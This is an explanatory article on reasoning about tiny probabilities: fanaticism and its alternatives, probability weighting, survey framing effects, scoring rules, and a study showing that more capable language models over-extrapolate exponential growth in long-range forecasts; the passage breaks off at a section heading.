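- Sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. They call this timidity.
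- A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The devil's offers imply that some prize would be large enough for the rescuer to accept a probability of 10^-10, but not that 10^15 lives is large enough. If each trade lowers the probability by 0.1%, it takes about 23,000 trades to get from certainty to 10^-10. If each trade also multiplied the number of lives by ten, the final prize would be vastly more than 10^15. To end at 10^15, each trade could add only about 0.12% more lives, and it is far less obvious that anyone should accept such trades.

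Kowalczyk's method gives an answer for 10^15. Suppose the 1,000 people are on a small island and the 10^15 are on a large one, but nobody knows who is on which. Choosing the small island gives each person about a 10^-12 chance of survival, because only 1,000 of the roughly 10^15 people are there. Gambling on the large island gives each person about a 10^-10 chance, which is 100 times higher. The gamble seems better because it improves everyone's chance, and learning who is on which island shouldn't change that. But it does matter who is on which island to anyone who thinks the 1,000 have a special claim because rescuers can certainly save them.

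Wilkinson argues from consistency. Suppose someone would never give up saving 1,000 lives for certain in exchange for a 10^-10 chance of saving any number, but would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^15. If both numbers of lives in the second choice are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^18, and this person must now refuse the gamble. It seems strange for the answer to change when both options grow by the same factor. A person could avoid this by refusing the gamble however small the sure good is. But then, somewhere between 10^-10 and certainty, there must be two almost equal probabilities such that a trivial good at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical good at the lower one.

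Other arguments rely on events that nobody can change. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under timid theories, the value of creating new lives can depend on how many people might exist in a distant galaxy. In some cases, these theories imply that creating a trillion times as many lives, with a trillion times the probability, is no better.

Wilkinson makes a related argument about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose a person who rejects fanaticism is very unsure how much good and bad that civilisation contained. If the uncertainty is wide enough, then once this unknown past value is added to both options, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure rescue to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. Nearly all decision theorists would then rank the gamble higher. Yet the person knows that after years of research they would rank the sure rescue higher, whatever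 the research found.

However, the uncertainty has to be extreme. For the rescuer's choice, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails and a width of 10 trillion lives meets Wilkinson's condition. That much uncertainty is absurd for one Bronze Age civilisation, although less so for life in the whole universe.

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) finds neither argument from distant events persuasive. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests it with a lottery, W, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without limit. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but always create one life fewer, so each is worse than W. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one far away,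 should be better than X here and Y far away.

But an extra coin toss can decide which of X and Y creates a single life, while the other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Both lotteries still have the right odds, and together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the same outcome would have to be better than itself. Russell concludes that separability can't be true in general if only the number of lives matters, though a restricted version may still support fanaticism. Wilkinson defends the argument from distant events against this criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

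Lottery W is also a problem for fanatics. Its expected number of lives is infinite, so someone who maximises expected lives must prefer a ticket for W to any result it could bring, and would swap whatever they won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas add that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. A civilisation that followed this rule might spend nearly everything on hopeless research into infinite happiness instead of building a utopia.

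### Putting a limit on value

Fanaticism loses its grip if value has an upper limit. One simple formula with a limit is

value(N) = N × M / (N + M)

where N is the number of lives saved and M is the limit. Suppose M is 10 billion. Saving 1,000 people is then worth almost exactly 1,000, while saving 10^15 is worth just under 10 billion. The gamble is worth about 10^-10 × 10^10, or one life, so the sure rescue is 1,000 times better. But the answer depends on where the limit lies. With a limit above about 10 trillion, the gamble wins again.

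A large enough prize can justify the gamble even if value grows more and more slowly with the number of lives. If value grew with the logarithm of that number, for example, it would still have no limit, and the gamble would be worth taking for a number of lives about 30 billion digits long.

A limit on value has strange consequences even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10^10 happy years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

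The value of a rescue may also depend on how many people have already lived. If the formula counts everyone who has ever lived, and 100 billion people have lived already, one more life is worth less than 1% of what the first was worth. A limit is even harder to accept for harm, because it implies that once enough people are suffering, further suffering hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of bad life become any less bad as they add up.

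### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. With a threshold of one in a billion, the rescuer can ignore the 10^-10 chance and save the 1,000.

A rule of ignoring outcomes below some threshold of probability gives different results depending on how people divide up the possibilities. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above the threshold, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who treated each version as a separate outcome would have to ignore them all.

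Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only an option's best and worst outcomes, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. Even then, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. The rule can also fail when many people follow it. If 10 billion people each ignore an independent 10^-10 chance of saving 10^15 lives, together they pass up a 63% chance of saving at least that many.

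Nicholas Smith defends ignoring tiny probabilities by arguing that practical rules must allow some margin of error, so nobody can be required to distinguish a minute chance from zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold for ignoring a probability would then need its own margin of error, which would create a higher threshold that also needed one, and so on until people could ignore any probability at all.

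Opponents of fanaticism can choose which of these drawbacks to accept, but they can't avoid them all. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three plausible principles: that rankings are never circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. Tarsney needs more controversial assumptions to argue from this conflict to even a weak form of fanaticism.

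### What remains a mistake

These theories disagree completely about the gamble, but most of them agree about ordinary numbers:

| How to value the lives | Better choice: 1,000 lives for certain, or a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 | Value of saving 100,000 for certain, compared with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | The gamble | 100 times |
| With a limit of 10 billion | The sure rescue | 99.999 times |
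| In proportion, ignoring chances below one in a billion | The sure rescue | 100 times |
| By the logarithm, ln(1 + N) | The sure rescue | 1.7 times |

Only a logarithmic value function comes close to justifying a flat response, and under it the 100,000th life is worth about a hundred-thousandth as much as the first. Even a logarithm rises faster than the amounts people offered in the bird survey.

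The clearest mistake is to prefer saving 98% of 150 people to saving all 150. Even Taurek could agree, because saving everyone is better for three people and worse for nobody. The 98% measure got more support when separate groups each saw only one measure, so perhaps nobody would have preferred it after seeing both, but anyone who did would be wrong on every view.

On any view that adds lives up without sharply discounting each additional one, it is also a mistake to give rescuing 100,000 people about the same public priority as rescuing 1,000 when the cost and the chance of success are the same. The same goes for favouring a programme in a smaller refugee camp over one that would save as many people in a larger camp, unless there is a special reason, such as a threat to the smaller camp's survival. Someone can refuse the mugger without making either mistake. A shopper who cares only about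 the survival of a species, or a donor whose gift feeds one child however many are hungry, may have good reason to give the same amount whatever the number.

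## How differences between small probabilities get lost

A 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected cost of $100, and a 0.01% chance has an expected cost of $1. Anyone who multiplies value by probability will pay a hundred times as much to remove the first risk as the second. Most people distinguish far less sharply between small chances, both when they make decisions and when they state probabilities of their own.

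### The weight of a 1% chance

In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, each outcome counts according to a decision weight, which can differ from its probability. Probability weighting is the curve that relates the two. In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the formula

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and α sets how far the curve departs from a straight line. If α is 1, the weight equals the probability. A typical value from choices about money is 0.65. For a 1% chance, −ln p is 4.605, which becomes 2.698 when raised to the power 0.65, and exp(−2.698) is 0.067.

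| Stated probability | Weight with α = 0.65 | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 145 |

All three chances get too much weight, but the rarest is overweighted by the largest factor, so the ratios between them shrink. A hundredfold difference in probability becomes less than a fivefold difference in weight (a response exponent of 0.33). If someone pays in proportion to these weights and offers $100 to remove a 0.01% risk, they would offer about $465 to remove a 1% risk of the same loss. An offer in proportion to the probabilities would be $10,000.

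The low end of the weighting curve is mostly extrapolated, because experiments rarely use probabilities below 1%. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%, close to Prelec's figure, but gives a 0.01% chance a weight of only 0.36%, a quarter of Prelec's. The weight falls more slowly than the probability in both formulas, but at different rates. Kahneman and Tversky had already warned in 1979 that people may either give very unlikely events too much weight or ignore them, so no smooth curve can be trusted near zero.

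The pattern can reverse when people learn the odds from experience. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who sampled a gamble repeatedly, without being told the probabilities, chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight. Small samples explain part of this. Someone who tries a gamble 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 1%, and a 99.8% chance if the probability is 0.01%, so in both cases the outcome will usually seem never to happen.

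### Fear and indifference

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when people react to how bad an outcome would be and disregard its likelihood. An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee shows how much this neglect depends on the outcome. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the outcome was losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The response exponent was 0.08 for the shock and 0.63 for the money, so a single weighting curve can't describe both.

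Neglect can also mean treating a risk as zero. In 1993, Gary McClelland and colleagues found that when people in laboratory markets bid for insurance against unlikely losses, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. The average bid is moderate, but hardly anyone bids close to it. The average may also stay the same when the probability changes, because it depends mainly on how many people are worried. If a fifth of people would pay $50 for protection from a frightening risk and the rest would pay nothing, the average is $10 whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

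### Noise and complexity

Some economists now think much of the weighting curve reflects the difficulty of valuing gambles rather than how people feel about risk. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to value gambles and then say how sure they were of their valuations. The less sure people were, the less their valuations changed with the probability. On this account, someone who doesn't know what a 0.01% chance is worth starts from a middling default and moves only part of the way towards the stated probability.

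This is enough to produce strong compression. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Suppose someone's default is 10%, and the person settles halfway between the default and the stated probability on a logarithmic scale of odds:

felt odds = √(stated odds × default odds)

A 1% chance then feels like 3.2%, and a 0.01% chance feels like 0.33%, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to about tenfold even without fear or hope.

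Ryan Oprea tested the idea in 2024 by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, some with money in them, and knew that they would receive the average amount per box for certain. If ten boxes held $25 each, the set was worth $2.50. People misjudged these sets much as they misjudged gambles with matching odds, which suggests that they have trouble combining the numbers. Daniel Banki and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of Oprea's participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that those who understood them treated the boxes and the gambles differently.

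The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. Doing the multiplication for people should help if they find it hard, but it won't change their minds if they simply dread the shock.

### Counting cases and forgetting the total

People may react differently to two statements of the same probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people find a risk of "10 in 200" more alarming than "1 in 20", although both are 5%. This is called denominator neglect, because people notice the number of cases and give too little thought to the total. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second is nearly twice as deadly.

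People are especially likely to make this mistake with small probabilities because they usually write them as "1 in X". One in 1,000 and one in a million differ only in the denominator, which people tend to neglect. A larger X also means a smaller risk. Schneider and colleagues note that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely because 700 is larger than 500. Using a common denominator avoids both problems, because 1,000 in a million is plainly more than 1 in a million.

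Percentages tend to make a risk seem smaller than counts of people do, even to professionals. In a 2000 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, compared with 41% when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would become violent. Schneider and colleagues suggest giving both forms together, but consider counts more useful for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

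### Three months or six

People also need to pay attention to scope when they state a probability, because an event is more likely to happen in a longer period. The best-known test of whether people do this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams.

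Tetlock and Dan Gardner tell the story in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. In early 2012 Syria's army was suffering mass defections and fighting had reached the capital, but President Bashar al-Assad's government still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. The project asked some forecasters how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and asked others the same question about six months. Kahneman had predicted that people would weigh the arguments for and against a collapse and ignore the deadline.

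He was right about ordinary forecasters, who put the chance at 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. No one answered both versions, so the superforecasters must have considered the length of the period without seeing the other version.

To see what the longer deadline should do, suppose the hazard is constant, meaning that a regime that survives one three-month period is just as likely to fall in the next. If the chance of falling in the first period is p, then

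chance over six months = 1 − (1 − p)²

because the regime has to survive twice.

| | Three months | Six months | Six months with a constant hazard | Implied chance of falling in the second three months, after surviving the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 11% |

A constant hazard is only a reference point, and the real hazard may rise or fall over time. A rebel offensive might be most dangerous in its first weeks, while new sanctions might take months to have an effect. The regime's survival is also evidence that it is secure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the regime is fragile, with an 80% chance of falling in each three-month period, and a 50% chance that it is secure and won't fall at all. The overall chance that it falls is 40% within three months but only 48% within six, because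 a regime that survives the first three months is probably a secure one.

So the superforecasters' figures need no special explanation, but the ordinary forecasters' do. With the same two kinds of regime, reaching 40% and 41% would take a 41% chance that the regime was fragile and a 97.5% chance that a fragile regime would fall within three months. Few people can have believed that the next three months would settle the matter so completely. It is much more likely that both groups simply thought the arguments for a collapse were slightly weaker than those against. (The regime eventually fell in December 2024.)

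The book's account appears to be based on *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), which attributes the superforecasters' success partly to skills specific to forecasting. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) says the 2015 article found that scope sensitivity is one of those skills, and defines scope sensitivity as adjusting probabilities for differences in region, time and quantity. The Assad question is an extreme example. On the other questions in the 2015 research, ordinary forecasters adjusted for scope, but not enough.

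Retellings also differ on the details. At a 2015 seminar published by Edge, an online magazine, Tetlock described the comparison as six months against twelve. The constant-hazard figures would be the same, since the second period is still twice the first. Tetlock compared the mistake to judging that a flood caused by an earthquake and a collapsed dam is more likely than a flood from any cause. In both cases, one event includes the other, so the broader one must be at least as probable.

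Superforecasters' skill may not extend to very small probabilities. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organisers chose tournament questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A forecaster who can tell 15% from 24%, a gap of only 0.2 orders of magnitude, may still have no sense of the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

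### Five percent or one in 15 million

A survey about human extinction shows how far stated probabilities can move. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. That estimate seems unremarkable because it lies between the tournament medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

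In a follow-up survey, the institute asked members of the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first gave them ten examples, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The estimates collapsed:

| | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Orders of magnitude apart |
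|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 5.9 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 5.8 |

At least two features of the question changed at once, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. One was the form of the answer. People who give percentages in whole numbers can't go below 1% without saying zero, whereas the X in "1 in X" can be as large as they like. People also tend to use percentages for everyday uncertainties, such as elections, and odds for lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% on one scale and one in a million on the other.

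The other change was the examples, which made tiny probabilities familiar and gave people something to compare with extinction. They may also have acted as anchors, pulling people's answers towards the numbers in them. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the figure for a newborn becoming president. People were also answering about extinction for a second time, and some may have thought harder about it.

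The difference between the impressions that percentages and counts make is far too small to explain a gap of this size. If "1 in 20" feels worse than "5%", people trying to express the same level of worry will choose a somewhat lower probability when they answer with a count, but not one 750,000 times lower.

The ratio between the two risks barely changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the risks compared, but hardly any idea of their absolute size. That makes it hard to treat the estimates from either format as what the public believes.

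The lower figure, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, is also hard to defend. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for large asteroid impacts, which adds up to about 1 in 13 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Not every large impact would kill everyone, but the lower figure still leaves very little probability for nuclear war, engineered diseases or anything else. The examples may have helped people grasp small probabilities without helping them judge how small the probability of extinction is.

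The format may affect experts and superforecasters less, because many had already thought about these risks and are used to working with probabilities. But the public's answers shifted so much that even a much weaker effect on experts would matter. If the format lowered experts' estimates by only one order of magnitude, a median of 6% would become 0.6%.

To separate the causes, researchers would need four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with one group in each pair seeing the examples. A further test could replace the rare examples with common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. In 2000 Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a scale with a magnifying glass drawn over the range from 0 to 1%, so that people had room to mark smaller chances. The Forecasting Research Institute later listed better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts as one of five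 topics for future research, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

### The floor under tiny estimates

People who calculate a probability can make the opposite mistake and take differences between tiny numbers too seriously. Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

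P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The result is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more favourable therefore soon stops helping:

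| Risk according to the report | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.000 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

If one report gives a probability of one in a million and another gives one in a trillion, the stated figures are six orders of magnitude apart, but a reader's resulting estimates should differ by a factor of two. Responding weakly to the stated number is correct here, and the reason is unrelated to fear or confusion.

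A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because many go unnoticed. Physics may have fewer errors than medicine. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. Ord and colleagues therefore consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation. In a chain of 100 such calculations, the chance of at least one error would be 9.5%.

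Correct arithmetic isn't enough, either. The theory has to be adequate for the purpose, and so does the model that applies it to the case. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

as long as calculation errors are independent of the other two. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, the argument as a whole has about a 3% chance of being unsound.

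Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong can move a middling estimate up or down, but it will nearly always raise an estimate of one in a billion, because there is almost no room below it. For the same reason, it lowers estimates that are very close to 100%. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might move a 10% estimate to 10.001%, but it matters when the stakes are enormous, because an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths.

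Careful analysis can still lower the floor. If a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the overall estimate falls to about two in a billion. Arguments that share a theory or a data set lower the estimate less, because one mistake can invalidate both.

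The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails. A flaw only returns people to whatever they had reason to believe without the argument, so it doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the report's one in a billion becomes two in a billion. When someone miscalculates a lottery ticket's chance of winning, thousands of past draws still show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A novel experiment has no such record, so a tiny estimate of its risk depends much more on the argument being right.

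## Long-range forecasts and scores that hide errors of magnitude

Someone who puts a risk at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000 is wrong by two orders of magnitude, but some of the most common ways of grading forecasts barely penalize the mistake.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a rule strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by stating what they really believe. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened fails this test, because someone who believes an event has a 60% chance would score 0.52 on average by saying so and 0.60 by claiming to be certain. But even a strictly proper rule can barely penalize large mistakes, because the definition doesn't fix how quickly the score worsens as a forecast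 moves away from the truth.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In both of these rules, a lower score is better:

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p instead of q will on average lose

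Brier: (p − q)²

logarithmic: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Forecasting a chance of 1 in 100,000 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 raises the expected loss by 0.00099², or about 0.000001, under the Brier score and by 0.0036 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) under the logarithmic score. Forecasting a 40% chance of heads for a fair coin raises it by 0.01 and 0.020 nats, respectively. The Brier score therefore penalizes the coin forecast about as much as 10,000 forecasts that are each wrong by a factor of 100, while the logarithmic score penalizes it about as much as six such forecasts.

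| Stated chance, when the truth is 1 in 1,000 | Expected Brier loss, in millionths | Expected logarithmic loss, in thousandths of a nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 400 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| 1 in 100 | 81 | 6.7 |

When the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an underestimate can lose at most a millionth of a point in Brier score, so a forecaster graded this way has almost no reason to work out whether a chance is 1 in 10,000 or one in a million. Rounding down to 0 can even improve the score. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, points out that a forecast of 0 scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400, although 0 rules out something that does happen and 1 in 400 is off by a factor of only 2.5. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake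 forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a true chance below 50%, a forecast of 0 scores better than any forecast more than twice the true chance. They also used 1 in 1,000 as their example, because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck.

Jewson concludes that forecasters should stop using the Brier score. A less drastic answer is that the choice of score depends on what the forecasts are for. Suppose a town will evacuate if the chance of an earthquake exceeds a threshold of 10%. Forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 then lead to the same decision. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score amounts to a weighted average over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them evenly, so thresholds below 1 in 1,000 get 0.1% of the total weight. The logarithmic score weights a threshold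 t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives each tenfold range of small thresholds about the same weight. It therefore suits people who, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) puts it, care about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

The drawback is the infinite loss in the first row. One forecast of 0 for something that happens ruins an otherwise excellent record, and a tiny nonzero forecast can still dominate an average.

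Neither score is very informative when there are only a few questions about rare events. If two forecasters answer 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 90% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the one who said 1 in 100,000 will beat the one who said 1 in 1,000 under both rules. The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error after about 6,500 questions with the logarithmic score and about 16,000 with the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' scores, which allows for the conclusion that the data don't show who is better.

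### Grading a forecast of a quantity

Many long-range forecasts concern an amount, such as the number of measles cases in 20 weeks. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the amount will be x or less, and z is the amount that occurs, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ z})² dx

where 1{x ≥ z} is 1 if x is at least z and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the amount be x or less?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

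The CRPS is in the same unit as the forecast. If 300 people fall ill, someone who predicted exactly 500 scores 200 cases. Someone who thought every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely scores 123, which is better, because some of that probability was near the right answer. If the range had gone up to 10,000, the score would have been 3,042. The CRPS has no upper limit, whereas a single Brier score can't exceed 1.

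### Worse forecasts from more capable models

This difference matters in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026), which asked up to 30 language models to forecast quantities that grow faster than a straight line and may then suddenly stop growing or fall. For each forecast, the models gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 5,000 cases, for example, means a 90% chance that there will be fewer than 5,000. The study then compared the models' CRPS with their general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks.

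The researchers started with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and conquer each other. They had computer players compete, paused each game partway through, and gave the models a long report on the state of the world. The models forecast each civilisation's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at seven later points. At the first point, more capable models did better, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. By the last point, the correlation was −0.42. It was negative for treasury, territory, population and cities, which often fall, and slightly positive for technologies, which can't fall in this game, and for the overall score.

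To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure slowed their spread. They gave the models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. More capable models were worse at forecasting the epidemics but better at forecasting the control, even when the drop was permanent, so sudden drops alone don't cause the problem. The researchers didn't test uninterrupted exponential growth, where strong extrapolation would presumably have helped.

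| Series | Furthest forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | Seventh point | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line control | 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
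| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

The last three rows need caution, because Merrill and colleagues chose those cases knowing that the growth had ended. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that when people grade only the forecasts that preceded an extreme event, whoever always predicts disaster looks best. Choosing only booms that ended similarly favors anyone who always expects a boom to end. A model that correctly estimated how often booms continue could do badly on this sample.

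The measles data avoid this problem, since they include all 1,339 usable state-seasons before the vaccine, mild and severe. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks and turned negative at longer range, as in the game. But this result depends heavily on the three models from the company Mistral. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation showed no such reversal for influenza, which rises less explosively.

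A separate experiment compared four versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Each continued 100 simulated epidemics. At day 210, the median CRPS was 190 for the smaller model before post-training and 230 after it. For the larger model, it was 680 before and 23,000 after. Averages were far worse, and even after the researchers discarded the highest and lowest tenth of results, the larger post-trained model's average error was 3.6 × 10^16 cases, in simulated populations of at most a million people. The models were given only a list of numbers, without the population limit. On straight-line series without a drop, the median CRPS was between 5 and 7 for all four versions.

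### The 90th percentile

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the upper end of the forecasts. For quantities in the game that can fall, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the first point to −0.57 at the last. The 10th percentile showed no such change. More capable models extrapolated the growth and raised their upper estimates accordingly, while their lower estimates stayed roughly the same.

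The upper estimates were usually too low. An accurate 90th percentile should exceed the outcome 90% of the time, but across all the models, the estimates did so only 61% of the time at the end of the game and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90%, although some of their misses were enormous. They also gave wider ranges, so they weren't more confident in the ordinary sense.

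A few such misses can decide a model's average, because the possible errors are lopsided. The part of the CRPS that depends on the 90th percentile charges in proportion to

0.9 × the shortfall, if the estimate is too low

0.1 × the excess, if the estimate is too high

If 1,000 people fall ill, an estimate of 0, the lowest possible, gets a penalty of 900. An estimate of one million gets a penalty of 99,900, even though the penalty for each excess case is a ninth of the penalty for each missed case. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the three Mistral models had average scores of about 390 to 420 cases, while several models that were more capable averaged over 100,000. Those averages don't show that the more capable models did worse in a typical season.

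The most striking miss came from Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, when it forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. It wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize" after a currency reform but followed the trend anyway. Its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual outcome, an error of 6.8 orders of magnitude. Because growth compounds, overestimating the monthly growth factor by 39% is enough to produce an error this large over 48 months.

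Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it, since four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked what had been happening in each country's economy. Telling models what the numbers represented helped with some series but not others. The correlation for COVID-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39 when the prompt named the country and the starting date, while the correlation for hyperinflation didn't change. A lack of reasoning is also an unlikely cause, since the pattern in the game was at least as strong among the 11 models that reasoned before answering. The study predates the flagship models of late 2026, which may handle these series differently.

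### Why threshold scores miss the problem

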